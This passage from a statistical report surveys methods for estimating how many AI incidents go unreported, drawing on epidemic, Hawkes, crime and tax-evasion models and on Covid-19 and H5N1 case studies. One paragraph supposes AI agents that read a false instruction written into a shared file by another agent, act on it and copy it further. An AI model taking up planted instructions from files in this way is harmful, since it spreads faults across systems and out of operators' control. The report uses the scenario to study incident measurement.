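The case for using an epidemic model is much stronger when one incident leads to another. A criminal who has learned to clone voices may teach the method to others or share the tool. The infectious unit is then the criminal, not the fraud. Susceptible criminals would use the method but have not yet learned it, infectious ones use it and pass it on, and removed ones are in prison or have moved on. One criminal may commit a single fraud and another a thousand, so the number of frauds is a poor guide to the number of people who have learned the method.

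Detecting a fraud can also speed its spread instead of slowing it, because wide publicity can teach the method to strangers. Bergström and colleagues' model allows for this by giving detected and undetected cases separate transmission rates, but the analyst then has to estimate both. If criminals learned the method only from the news, unreported frauds would not contribute to its spread.

Faults that pass between connected AI systems fit an epidemic model more closely. Suppose one AI agent writes a false instruction into a shared file, and other agents read it, act on it and copy it into further files. The susceptible systems are those that can read the files but have not yet taken up the instruction. An operator could count them and record when each system took up the instruction and when an engineer removed it. If the operator adds no systems in the meantime, the population is also closed,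 as in the model.

AI systems can fail at the same time without one failure spreading to another. A faulty update can reach 10,000 systems on the same morning and make each fail independently. A new voice-cloning product can lead many criminals to discover the same fraud without learning it from each other. Growth in reports is not enough to distinguish these cases from contagion, because growth in AI use can produce the same curve.

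To justify a transmission term, researchers would need to trace some incidents to earlier ones, for instance through identical scripts or logs that show which system read which file. They would then have to measure how many new incidents each source causes and for how long. A good test would be to cut a suspected link. If the operator blocks access to a shared file for some systems chosen at random, those systems should have fewer failures. To estimate the hidden share from the curve, researchers would also have to know the size of the susceptible group, show that incidents are using up a substantial part of it, and find out whether hidden incidents spread as readily as reported ones.

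The popularity of shared deepfake tools is easier to measure. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted the stars users gave to eight major open-source deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved the weight of a star every 24 months to approximate the number of tools still in use. They treat this measure as one of exposure, not transmission. The result doesn't show who used a tool for fraud or where they learned to do it.

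### Self-exciting models with missing events

Hawkes models describe events that trigger further events, without requiring a limited supply of susceptible people. The rate of new events at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of background events, which arise on their own. The sum runs over all earlier events, each of which raises the rate by an amount g that usually fades with time. The branching ratio, the average number of events that one event directly triggers, corresponds to the reproduction number. Such models are usually fitted using the likelihood, but *ABC Learning of Hawkes Processes with Missing or Noisy Event Times* (2020) explains that missing events make it intractable.

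Missing events also hide contagion. If incident A triggers B and B triggers C, but nobody reports B, then C can look like a background event. Sornette and Werner studied this effect in earthquakes, where those too small to detect can trigger larger ones, in *Apparent Clustering and Apparent Background Earthquakes Biased by Undetected Seismicity*. They calculate that when 55 percent of the earthquakes in a catalogue appear to have been triggered by others, the true share may be 75 percent. *Revisiting Seismicity Criticality* (2024) presents a correction for this kind of bias and tests it on synthetic data.

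Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become about ten times as numerous with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so seismologists can use the earthquakes they detect to estimate how many smaller ones there are. Sornette and Werner still need to know the size of the smallest earthquake that can trigger others, which nobody can observe directly. AI incidents have no established law relating small harms to large ones.

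Crime is a closer comparison, because people both commit offences and report them. Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*, describe a simulation of crime in Bogotá that deletes events at random in two rounds, first to match the city's victimisation rates and then to imitate under-reporting. They fitted an ordinary Hawkes model to six years of reported crimes and estimated the background parameter at about 4.5, while the simulation used 100. By the model's formula, each simulated crime triggered an average of about 0.94 others, but the fitted values imply only about 0.27.

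Das and colleagues then developed a method that simulates crimes and keeps each one with a probability equal to its district's known reporting rate. The method trains a neural network to distinguish the remaining simulated crimes from the reported data, and adjusts the Hawkes parameters to make the two harder to tell apart. In a test on simulated data, it correctly identified eight of the ten areas with the most reported crime. Across 27 combinations of parameters, including the original one, it identified about 75 percent of these areas on average. However, the method needs reporting rates as an input, and the reporting rate is what an analyst of AI incidents wants to estimate. Bogotá's rates come from a survey by the city's chamber of commerce.

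In a supplement to the paper, Das and colleagues consider unknown reporting rates and prove that, under their assumptions, the crime rate can be recovered only up to a constant factor. They propose to fix the factor by requiring the reporting function to add up to 1 over the map. This settles the relative rates between districts but sets the overall level by convention. Their proof also uses the full history of events, which a researcher with missing reports doesn't have.

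The clustering of pairs of reports is not always enough to estimate p. Suppose that in one series each incident triggers 0.5 others on average and half of all incidents are reported. A second series has five times as many incidents, each triggers 0.75 others on average, the triggering effect fades twice as fast, and a tenth of incidents are reported. If g declines exponentially, both series have the same average number of reports, and pairs of reports cluster to the same extent. Patterns among three or more reports might distinguish the two series, but only with a lot of data and the right formula for g.

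Hawkes models work much better with missing events when researchers know which periods went unobserved. *A Multivariate Hawkes Process with Gaps in Observations* (2016) recovered the parameters of simulated series with at least 70 percent of events missing, where the missing events fell in known gaps and the record was complete between them. An AI company could create such data by examining every failure in certain weeks and none in others, but news databases aren't known to be complete for any week.

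### Count models for under-reporting

Statisticians have also built models of under-reporting that leave out contagion. Stoner and colleagues applied one to tuberculosis in 557 small regions of Brazil between 2012 and 2014. Tuberculosis is infectious, but their model does not include transmission. One equation relates the true number of cases to unemployment, urbanisation, crowded housing and the indigenous share of the population. Another relates the share of cases reported to how promptly patients begin treatment, which indicates how well a local health programme works.

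The case counts determine only the product of incidence and the share of cases reported, so the model needs an informed prior (a range of plausible values) for the average reported share. Stoner and colleagues based theirs on World Health Organization studies that put detection in Brazil at 91, 84 and 87 percent in the three years. The prior centred on about 88 percent, with most of its weight between roughly 70 and 96 percent. The results suggested that tens of thousands of cases a year may have gone unreported. The reported share in regions with the slowest treatment was about two-thirds of the share in regions with the fastest.

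A comparable prior for AI incidents would be far wider. If an analyst believed only that the reported share lay between 0.1 and 10 percent, 1,000 reports could represent anything from 10,000 to a million incidents. Narrowing the range without evidence would not help, because in Stoner and colleagues' simulations the model's margins of error became unreliable when the prior was both narrow and far from the truth.

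Complete counts for a subset of incidents can replace the prior or add to it. In the simulations, such counts reduced uncertainty more than a tighter prior did. For AI, the closest example is self-driving cars in California, whose operators must report collisions. But a complete record of collisions would help estimate unreported chatbot incidents only if the same equation described harm from both cars and chatbots, and there is little reason to expect that.

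The analyst must also decide which equation each variable belongs in, because fitting the model does not determine this. Speaking English, for example, may increase both the use of AI products and the chance that a database records an incident, in which case including it in only one equation would distort the estimates.

*Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) develops models with one equation for whether someone breaks a rule and another for whether an inspector notices. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applies the approach to audits by the US Internal Revenue Service. The method relies on variables that affect only detection, such as the examiner's identity, which should affect how much evasion an audit finds but not how much the taxpayer committed. If one examiner finds $300 of evasion per return and another finds $600 on comparable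 returns, the first probably misses more.

This comparison gives only relative detection rates, so the second examiner might find all the evasion or only half of it. Feinstein's model derives absolute rates from its assumptions about how evasion and detection vary, which in effect give the best examiners detection rates of about 75 to over 90 percent. The average examiner then detects about half of all evasion, so each dollar found implies nearly two dollars evaded. A version limited to underreported income gave multipliers of 2.38 for 1982 and 3.03 for 1985. Feinstein's estimate of the total tax gap for 1987, $83.7 billion, was close to the $84.9 billion the IRS estimated using a different method. That agreement supports the result, but Feinstein still advised caution about the absolute rates.

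Feinstein showed that the absolute levels cannot be separated when both probabilities are exponential functions of their variables. Other formulas can separate them, because a detection rate cannot exceed 100 percent and its growth must slow as it approaches that limit. If better press coverage doubles the odds that an incident gets reported, a reported share of 50 percent rises to 67 percent, a factor of 1.33. A share of 1 percent rises by a factor of 1.98, and a share of 0.1 percent by a factor of 1.998. Sparse data could not distinguish the last two factors. If the reported share of AI incidents is small, as it probably is, these incidents fall close to the exponential case, in which Feinstein's method fails.

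A sudden increase in scrutiny can serve the same purpose as a strict examiner. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal in 2001. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them closely. Dyck and colleagues compared how often frauds came to light at these companies and at others, counting only frauds that had begun before the extra scrutiny. If the scrutiny had exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the rate at other companies divided by the rate at those clients would be the share of frauds normally detected. The scrutiny probably missed some, so this ratio is an upper limit on that share.

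The best estimate was 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. It depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies before the collapse. This is plausible because earlier studies had found no difference in quality between Andersen's audits and those of other firms.

Estimating unreported AI incidents this way would require a similar increase in scrutiny, unrelated to the amount of harm. Atherton's search of the Kosovan press increased detection in one country, but fake election videos had prompted the search. Comparing Kosovo with its neighbours therefore would not separate the effect of better detection from a possible difference in harm. A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing companies at random for a thorough inspection.

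Repeated reports of the same event can also be used to estimate the share of events that get reported. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) studies problems that residents report to a city agency. The rate of further reports after the first shows how readily people report a problem. If a problem attracts one report every ten days on average and lasts ten days, it has a 37 percent chance of never being reported.

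A simple version of this calculation gives an implausibly low estimate of the incidents missing from the AI Incident Database. In September 2026 the database held about 1,700 incidents and 8,000 reports, or 4.7 reports per incident. If reports arrived independently and at the same rate for every incident, only about 1 percent of incidents would have none, and the database would be missing fewer than 20. Neither assumption holds, because newspapers copy stories from one another, and a chatbot linked to a death attracts far more coverage than a wrongly rejected job application. The incidents in the database are largely those likely to attract several reports.

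### Existing work on AI incidents

No published study appears to have fitted an undetected compartment to AI incidents. Researchers have borrowed other ideas from public health. Mengesha and colleagues compare AI systems with pathogens because in both cases the size of the exposed population is unknown and records of harm are incomplete. Here the AI system causes the harm, and no incident has to infect another. Their method uses epidemiology's standard case definitions and its separation of exposure from the rate of harm.

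Abraham and colleagues borrow more of the language of epidemics. They place each kind of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A harm is "endemic" if it persists at a stable rate after adjustment for exposure, whether or not it spreads. They use statistical models to look for hidden phases or sudden changes in the series of reports, but not to estimate how many incidents are hidden. After a test on self-driving cars, they concluded that such models were inadequate for determining risk and that experts should use them only as an aid.

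The deepfake analysis does try to account for changing press interest, using the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to remove the effect of public attention from the incident counts. This could prevent an analyst from mistaking lost interest for a decline in harm, but it works only if attention affects reporting and is not itself affected by harm. A real increase in deepfake fraud would also lead more people to search for the term, so the adjustment could remove part of that increase from the counts.

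## How well fitted models recover the hidden share

Researchers have tested models with undetected compartments on simulated and real outbreaks. In a simulation, they know how many infections went undetected and can compare that number with the model's estimate. In a real outbreak, they need an outside check, such as a serosurvey, because a wrong estimate can fit the reported cases as well as the right one.

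### Simulated outbreaks

In *Resolving parameter uncertainty in SIR models through population-level serological surveillance*, Pant, Levine and colleagues (2026) simulated an outbreak in a population of 1 million, starting with 50 infectious people. The transmission rate was 0.2 per day and infections lasted ten days on average, so the first patients each infected about two others. The simulated clinics found only some of the infections.

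Pant and colleagues first fitted an ordinary SIR model, which treats the detected cases as if they were all the infections. When clinics found 1 infection in 50, the fitted curve stayed within 2 percent of the data, but the recovery rate was wrong by about 1,000 percent, the transmission rate by about 500 percent and the reproduction number by about 50 percent. Because so few of the 1 million people were recorded as cases, the fitted parameters describe a disease that lasts less than a day and barely spreads, with each patient infecting only about 1.1 others. A health authority relying on this fit would conclude that immunising a tenth of the population could stop the outbreak, when the true figure is half.

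If researchers already know how long infections last, fitting an SIR model to raw under-reported counts gives a transmission rate that is too low, as *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* explains.

In a second experiment, clinics found 1 infection in 10, and the reported share was one of the model's unknowns. Pant and colleagues fitted the model more than 1,000 times from random starting values. Many fits matched the detected cases perfectly but implied very different numbers of infections. The case counts determined the effective reproduction number. They also determined the ratio of the transmission rate to the reported share, but not either one separately, in line with the theorem that Bergström and colleagues proved.

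Adding a single antibody survey to the case counts resolved the ambiguity. The estimates stayed close to the true values even when Pant and colleagues added 40 percent noise to the case counts and 10 percent to the survey. A survey of 1,000 antibody tests, which they estimated would cost about $69,000, would be enough for a population of 1 million if more than 2 percent of people have had the infection.

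The simulated conditions were favourable. The reported share never changed, the data covered the whole outbreak, including its decline, and Pant and colleagues gave the model the true population size. They acknowledge that an SIR model is harder to identify when the population size is unknown, even if every infection is recorded. When the survey underestimated past infections by 10 to 30 percent, the other estimates also became less accurate.

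Kalachev, Graham and Landguth (2024) recovered the reported share without a survey in *A simple modification to the classical SIR model*. They simulated an outbreak among 100,000 people, kept 1, 50 or 99 percent of the cases as reported, and estimated reported shares of 1.03, 50.02 and 99.01 percent. They succeeded because they gave the model the number of people susceptible at the start. By Bergström and colleagues' theorem, that number is enough to determine the reported share. They also added only 1 percent noise.

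With real data, the number of susceptible people has to be estimated. Kalachev and colleagues applied their model to the 2016–17 flu season in Missoula County, Montana, which had 115,983 residents. They subtracted the residents probably protected by vaccination, which left 96,405 susceptible, and concluded that 1.2 percent of flu cases had been reported. That implies 53,572 infections, or 46 percent of the county. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated 29 million flu illnesses nationwide that season, about 9 percent of the population. The CDC figure excludes infections without symptoms, but those are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. Immunity from earlier flu seasons could explain part of it. If half of the 96,405 people had already been immune, the same case curve would imply a reported share of 2.4 percent and half as many infections.

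For Covid-19 in the same county in autumn 2020, the model estimated that 99 percent of infections had been reported. Kalachev and colleagues attribute this to public awareness and thorough testing and tracing, but the CDC estimated that about 25 percent of infections were reported nationally over a longer period. Their fit also implies that people stopped being infectious after about 15 hours and infected an average of 1.03 others. Few people could have developed symptoms, taken a test and gone into isolation that quickly. Pant and colleagues' ordinary SIR model also produced a very short infection and a reproduction number close to 1 when it left out undetected cases.

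The estimated reported share depends heavily on the length of the infectious period. If the period had been one week, each infected person would have had to infect 1.32 others to match the same early growth, and the outbreak would have reached 44 percent of the county instead of 5.5 percent. The same final number of reports would then mean a reported share of about 13 percent. A researcher who knew the infectious period from medical studies could have ruled out the 99 percent figure.

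### Choosing between equally good fits

When several fits match the reports equally well, a modeller could choose the one that gives the simplest account of the data. Cui, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Accurately Estimating Unreported Infections using Information Theory*, did this using the minimum description length principle. The principle favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the explanation and the errors it leaves. Their method has four steps:

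1. Fit an existing epidemic model to the reported infections in the usual way.
2. Try every reported share from 1 to 100 percent. Divide the reported infections by each one to get a possible series of total infections, and fit the model again to both series.
3. Count the bits needed to describe the parameters, the total infections and the remaining errors, and keep the reported share with the lowest count.
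4. Adjust the daily totals to shorten the description further.

By 11 March 2020, Minneapolis had reported 16 Covid-19 infections. The usual fit put the total at 182 and the new method put it at 301, while later studies suggested about 300. Cui and colleagues compared the two approaches with serosurveys in Minneapolis, South Florida, Philadelphia and San Francisco, using two epidemic models. The new method was closer to the surveys in all eight comparisons, with errors 1.2 to 7.2 times smaller. In South Florida, the usual fit overestimated infections with one epidemic model and underestimated them with the other, and the new method corrected both errors.

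This is good evidence that the method improved those two models, because Cui and colleagues did not use the surveys in the fitting. But the shortest explanation of a set of reports may not be the true one. The method also needs a realistic model of how the disease spreads before it can compare explanations, and both models that Cui and colleagues used had already performed well on Covid-19.

### Covid-19 in 375 Chinese cities

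*Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2020) used a different kind of extra information, travel between cities, to estimate what share of infections China had documented before it restricted travel to and from Wuhan on 23 January 2020.

Li and colleagues' model divides the infectious people in each of 375 cities into documented and undocumented groups. A person in the undocumented group transmits the virus at a fraction μ of the rate for a person in the documented group. Travellers carry infections between cities. The travel data came from the location service of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and covered the weeks around the 2018 Lunar New Year, which they matched to the same weeks of the 2020 holiday. Tencent recorded 1.73 billion trips, but the transport ministry counted 2.97 billion, so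 the model includes a factor that increases the Tencent figures.

Li and colleagues fitted the model to the 801 documented cases from the period before the restrictions. They ran many simulations in parallel and repeatedly adjusted six parameters to bring the simulated cases closer to the real ones in each city. The main results for 10 to 23 January were:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
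| Share of infections documented | 14% | 10–18% |
| Contagiousness of an undocumented infection, relative to a documented one | 55% | 46–62% |
| Reproduction number | 2.38 | 2.03–2.77 |
| New infections in Wuhan | 13,118 | 2,974–23,435 |
| New infections in China | 16,829 | 3,797–30,271 |

Dividing 801 cases by 16,829 infections gives about 5 percent instead of 14. In the model, an average of nine days pass between a person becoming infectious and a laboratory confirming the case, so many infections from those two weeks were not yet on record.

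Undocumented infections were less contagious than documented ones but much more numerous. Of every 100 infectious people, 14 were documented and 86 were not, and those 86 transmitted as much as 47 documented people would have. When Li and colleagues reran the simulation without transmission from undocumented people, the number of documented cases fell by 79 percent.

### Why travel between cities helps

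A single early case curve could not have produced these estimates. In the model, growth depends on the average contagiousness of all infectious people. If 14 percent of infections are documented and the rest are 55 percent as contagious, this average is 61 percent of the documented rate. It would also be 61 percent if half were documented and the rest were 23 percent as contagious, so cases in one city would grow equally fast in both situations.

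Now suppose this city has 100 documented infections, and 1 in 1,000 of its residents travels to each of 100 smaller cities. If half of infections are documented, the city has 200 infected people, who bring the virus to about 18 of the smaller cities. If 14 percent are documented, it has 714 infected people, who bring the virus to about 51. If each infected traveler leads to 20 infections, clinics in the smaller cities document about 200 infections in both situations. In the first, the 18 cities document about 11 each, and in the second, 49 of the 51 document about 4 each. The number of cities with documented infections therefore helps to estimate the hidden infections, which the total alone does not.

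Li and colleagues tested their method on outbreaks they simulated with the same model. They recovered all six parameters at once, and could distinguish outbreaks with a high documented share and barely contagious undocumented infections from outbreaks with a low documented share and more contagious undocumented infections. They attribute this to the data from many cities and the travel between them. The tests show that the fitting works if the model is correct, but not that the virus spread through China as the model assumes.

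The model also needs an upper limit on the number of infections at the start. Li and colleagues tried limits from 1,500 to 2,500 and got similar results. A limit far outside this narrow range might have changed the documented share, because early in an outbreak a model can fit the same cases with more infections and a lower share.

Li and colleagues reported that the estimate of 14 percent was consistent with data from outside the model, the infection rate among foreign citizens evacuated from Wuhan. The evacuees were not a random sample of Wuhan's residents, so their infection rate is weaker evidence than a proper survey would have been.

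The total number of infections remained very uncertain. The upper end of the interval for Wuhan is nearly eight times the lower end, while the upper end for the documented share is less than twice the lower end. The narrower interval also depended on details of the analysis. The preprint, *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (COVID-19)*, also put the documented share at 14 percent, but with an interval of 9 to 26 percent.

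### The documented share after 23 January

Li and colleagues refitted the model to cases after the travel restrictions. The documented share rose to 65 percent for 24 January to 3 February, with an interval of 60 to 69 percent. Testing had become faster and more widely available, and people who felt ill were more likely to seek care. Li and colleagues advise caution about this estimate because conditions were still changing.

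The share of infections that were reported rose from 14 to 65 percent, so the same number of infections would produce 4.6 times as many reports. Over the same period, however, the reproduction number fell from 2.38 to 1.34.

### Other estimates and criticism

Other models of the same outbreak gave lower reported shares. Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2021), in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, estimated 5.0 percent for Wuhan (interval 3.6 to 7.4 percent). *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* gives 3.5 percent for mainland China before 19 January and 36.6 percent afterwards. *Estimation of Unreported Novel Coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2) Infections from Reported Deaths* estimated from deaths that 92.9 percent of cases before 23 January went unreported. This implies about twice as many infections per reported case as Li and colleagues' 86 percent, because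 it leaves 7.1 percent reported instead of 14, though the paper describes the two estimates as nearly in line.

All four models estimate that China missed most infections in early January. Their estimates range from about 700 to 2,900 infections for every 100 reported cases. Some of this difference may be real, because the studies cover different dates and places. But the intervals for the 3.5 and 5.0 percent estimates do not overlap with Li and colleagues' interval, so at least some of the intervals probably leave out uncertainty about the choice of model.

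In *Pitfalls in Modeling Asymptomatic COVID-19 Infection*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2021) criticise the category of undocumented infections because it combines people who were ill but untested with people who never noticed their infection, and the model treats both as equally contagious. Yang and colleagues also argue that detection varied by place. Outside Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan, most people with mild symptoms went to fever clinics and got tested, and health officials traced their contacts.

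The variation between places is a serious problem for Li and colleagues' method, which relies on comparing 375 cities and assumes the same documented share for all of them. In the example above, better detection in the smaller cities would change the number of cities with cases and the number of cases in each. When the model is fitted, these changes could be mistaken for a difference in hidden infections.

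Yang and colleagues' other main objection is weaker. They point out that no observational study had found a share close to 86 percent, and cite 30.8 percent for Japanese evacuees from Wuhan. The 30.8 percent is the share of infections without symptoms. The 86 percent also includes people who felt ill but had no laboratory test, so it should be higher.

### India's first two waves

*Counting the uncounted* (Saikia, Bora and Bora, 2024) adds an undetected compartment to a model of Covid-19 in India. They fitted the model with a neural network trained both to match the reported cases and to satisfy the model's equations. They estimated that there were 4.58 undetected people for each detected one in the first wave and 1.30 in the second.

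Both ratios compare the peak number of people with an active undetected infection to the peak number with an active detected one. They do not directly measure how many infections went undetected over a whole wave. Saikia and colleagues assume that both groups take 21 days to recover, so the ratio over the whole wave should be similar to the ratio of the peaks. If undetected people instead recovered in 7 days, a peak ratio of 4.58 would correspond to about 14 undetected infections for each detected one.

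Taken at face value, the ratios mean India detected 18 percent of infections in the first wave and 43 percent in the second. Serosurveys suggest a much lower share. Saikia and colleagues cite one from a rural part of southern India that found 7 undetected infections for each confirmed case, and another that put infections in the first wave at 17 times the official number. They say their results agree well with these surveys, but acknowledge that 4.58 is lower than earlier estimates.

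For Delhi's first wave, the model gives 9.6 undetected people for each detected one, or 10.6 infections per case. Earlier estimates for the city that agreed with serosurveys were higher, at 13 or more. SUTRA's national estimate of 32 infections per case was also far above the 5.6 that Saikia and colleagues' ratio implies for the first wave.

Saikia and colleagues had no survey to determine the number of undetected people. Their model lets transmission rates change over time according to formulas chosen in advance, so a slowdown in cases need not mean that few susceptible people are left. The estimated ratios probably depend heavily on those formulas.

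### Bird flu in US dairy herds

In early 2024, the H5N1 bird flu virus began spreading among dairy cows in the United States. Many farmers were unwilling to report suspicious symptoms, according to *Epidemiological and clinical aspects of highly pathogenic avian influenza H5N1*. *A mathematical model of H5N1 influenza transmission in US dairy cattle* (Rawson, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many outbreaks the official figures missed, using far more background data than most models of human disease have.

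Rawson and colleagues simulated infections within each herd and the sale of infected cows to other herds. They took the number and size of herds, about 9.3 million cows in 35,974 herds, from the 2022 agricultural census, and the movement of cattle between states from a model based on veterinary certificates. Genetic studies of the virus indicated that the epidemic had started in Texas in December 2023. Using a formula developed with veterinarians, they also assumed that a farm was more likely to report an outbreak if more of its cows were infected.

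They fitted the model to the date of the first detected outbreak in each state. They did not use the number of reported outbreaks because contact tracing and other changes in effort had distorted it. They then ran 20,000 simulations and compared the outbreaks that farms should have reported by early December 2024 with those they did report. Six states show the range of results:

| State | Outbreaks reported | Reports expected by the model (95% interval) | Simulations with no reports |
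|---|---|---|---|
| California | 520 | 339 (3–809) | 1.0% |
| Colorado | 64 | 57 (0–139) | 7.7% |
| Texas | 26 | 322 (197–376) | 0% |
| Ohio | 1 | 1,004 (279–1,487) | 0% |
| Arizona | 0 | 34 (1–51) | 2.3% |
| Wisconsin | 0 | 454 (1–2,729) | 1.9% |

Texas reported about 8 percent of the outbreaks the model expected it to report. That expected number already allows for some outbreaks going unreported in every state, so 8 percent is not the share of all Texas outbreaks that farms reported. The model uses the same reporting formula for every state, and California, with 72 percent of reported outbreaks, largely determined the level of reporting the formula predicts. The table therefore shows how far each state's reporting fell short of California's.

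Fitting the model hardly narrowed the estimate of the overall reported share. Rawson and colleagues first treated every value of the reporting parameter between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and after fitting, the 95 percent interval still ran from 0.091 to 0.986. They could not determine from the dates of first detection how many outbreaks went unreported, even with a complete census of herds and detailed information on cattle movements.

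Tests of retail milk support the conclusion that the virus was widespread early. *Retail Milk Monitoring of Influenza A(H5N1) in Dairy Cattle, United States, 2024–2025* found genetic material from influenza A in 36 percent of samples between 13 April and 3 May 2024. At about that time, less than 0.1 percent of herds had been reported as infected. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because dairies mix milk from many farms, so one infected herd can contaminate a large batch.

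Later figures cast doubt on some of the state-level results. The model predicted that 27 states (interval 22 to 32) would have reported outbreaks by December 2024, but only 16 had. Fifteen months later, after the government had expanded testing, the total was 19, according to *A longitudinal study of influenza A viral detection*. Some states may still have missed outbreaks, but the virus may also have reached fewer states than the model predicted. If so, a low count in a state like Ohio would partly reflect a lack of infections rather than poor reporting.

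### Information from outside the case counts

In Kalachev and colleagues' simulations, knowing the size of the susceptible population was enough to recover the reported share, but only with very little noise in the data. Knowing the infectious period would have shown that their result for Covid-19 in Missoula was implausible. Li and colleagues used travel between cities to separate the documented share from contagiousness, which works provided that all cities detected infections equally well. Data on cattle movements helped Rawson and colleagues compare states, but not measure the overall reported share. A survey was the most reliable addition because it measures infections that clinics missed.

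AI incident databases have none of this information, and most incidents have no susceptible population, infectious period or spread between places that anyone could measure. Of these additions, only a random survey would work without transmission, as long as it could detect the relevant harms.

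## Estimating hidden infections from testing data

Researchers can also estimate hidden infections from testing data, without modelling how a disease spreads. Most AI incidents do not spread, so these methods suit them better than fitted epidemic models do, if someone keeps the equivalent of testing records.

In a hypothetical example, two towns of the same size each report 100 infections in a week. Clinics ran 200 tests in the first town and 5,000 in the second, so positivity is 50 percent in the first and 2 percent in the second. The first town therefore probably has far more undetected infections. We can see this difference only if we know the number of negative results (100 in the first town and 4,900 in the second) as well as the case counts.

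To estimate infections in the whole town from positivity, a researcher also has to know how clinics choose whom to test and how often the test gives a wrong result. If doctors test only people with a high fever, for example, the researcher can infer little about everyone else from a positivity of 50 percent.

### Correcting for untested people and test error

*Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* (Wu, Mertens and colleagues, 2020) estimated Covid-19 infections in each US state up to 18 April 2020. By then the country had run only 11 tests per 1,000 people, mostly on patients with moderate to severe symptoms. The data came from the COVID Tracking Project, which also graded how completely each state reported its tests. Thirty-five states and the District of Columbia met all the project's criteria, which included reporting negative results reliably.

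The method, probabilistic bias analysis, gives every unknown quantity a prior, draws a value at random from each prior, calculates the number of infections, and repeats this 10,000 times. Wu and colleagues used seven priors:

| Quantity | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tested people with moderate to severe symptoms | 93% | 0–100% |
| Share of untested people with moderate to severe symptoms | 2.5% | 0–15% |
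| Positivity of untested people with such symptoms, relative to tested people | 90% | 80–100% |
| Positivity of untested people with mild or no symptoms, relative to tested people | 15% | 0.2–40% |
| Share of people with a positive test who have mild or no symptoms | 42% | 25–70% |
| Sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive | 86% | 65–100% |
| Specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative | 99.99% | 99.98–100% |

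A single round of the calculation might go as follows for a state with 1 million residents, 10,000 tests and 2,000 positives, which is close to the national proportions:

1. Positivity among tested people is 20 percent, and 990,000 people have not taken a test.
2. If 4 percent of untested people have moderate to severe symptoms and would test positive 90 percent as often as tested people, their positivity is 18 percent. That makes 7,128 positives among 39,600 people.
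3. If the other 950,400 would test positive only 4.5 percent as often as tested people, their positivity is 0.9 percent, which adds 8,554.
4. Together with the 2,000 confirmed cases, there would be 17,682 positives if everyone took a test.
5. Some of these would be false positives, and the test would miss some infected people. The correction is:

**infections = (positives − (1 − specificity) × population) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

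With average values for the test, this gives (17,682 − 100) / 0.8599, or about 20,400 infections, ten for every confirmed case.

The values in steps 2 and 3 differ from the averages in the table because the averages conflict with other evidence. With the averages, the calculation gives about 41,000 infections, and 87 percent of the untested people who would test positive have mild or no symptoms. In studies that tested people both with and without symptoms, that share was between 25 and 70 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore gave more weight to combinations of values that agreed with those studies, a technique called Bayesian melding. The values in the example put the share at 55 percent, within that range, and so give half as many infections.

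Wu and colleagues estimated 6,454,951 infections nationwide against 721,245 confirmed cases, or about nine infections per case. The 95 percent interval ran from 2.2 million to 14.9 million, or 3 to 20 times the confirmed number. They attributed 86 percent of the gap (84 percent in the paper's results section) to incomplete testing and the rest to test error. Estimates for individual states ranged from 5 to 33 infections per confirmed case.

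Most changes to the priors made little difference, except for assuming a higher positivity among untested people with mild or no symptoms, a group that includes nearly the whole population. In the example, raising their relative positivity from 4.5 to 7.5 percent increases the estimate from 20,400 to 27,100. This assumption had to come from outside the routine testing data, and the evidence for it was thin. In Iceland, 0.6 percent of people with mild or no symptoms tested positive in a random sample, while among pregnant women without symptoms the figure was 2.9 percent at Connecticut hospitals and 13.7 percent in New York City.

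The method also assumes the same relative positivity in every state, although states differed in how strictly they rationed tests. If the state in the example stopped testing 5,000 people with mild symptoms, 250 of whom would have tested positive, positivity would rise from 20 to 35 percent. The estimate for untested people would then rise by three-quarters without any new infections. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that positivity may be a poor guide to infection in the general population where testing is scarce.

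### How positivity changes as testing expands

In *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis (2024) tried to measure this selection instead of assuming it. If doctors first test the patients most likely to be infected, the share of positive tests should fall as they test more people, and how fast it falls indicates how unusual the first patients were.

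Suppose a town of 100,000 people gets 200 positives from 1,000 tests one day and 270 positives from 1,500 tests the next. Overall positivity has fallen from 20 to 18 percent. The extra 500 tests found 70 more infections, a positivity of 14 percent. If the people still untested are no more likely to be infected than the additional 500 people tested, the town has between 270 and 14,060 infections.

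Narrowing this range requires a formula for how positivity continues to fall. The one that Benatia and colleagues chose amounts to:

**positivity = r × (1 + e^(g + bn))**

Here n is the number of tests and r is the positivity the town would have if everyone took a test. The number g sets how strongly testing favours infected people when tests are scarce, and b, which is negative, sets how quickly that preference fades. Two days of data cannot determine three unknowns, so very different values of r fit the town equally well:

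| Number of tests | Positives if r = 3% | Positives if r = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,500 | 270 | 270 |
| 2,000 | 325 | 330 |
| 5,000 | 462 | 640 |
| 100,000 (everyone) | 3,000 | 12,000 |

A third day with 2,000 tests would hardly help, because chance alone could easily change the number of positives by more than five. The two curves separate clearly only once the town tests several percent of its residents.

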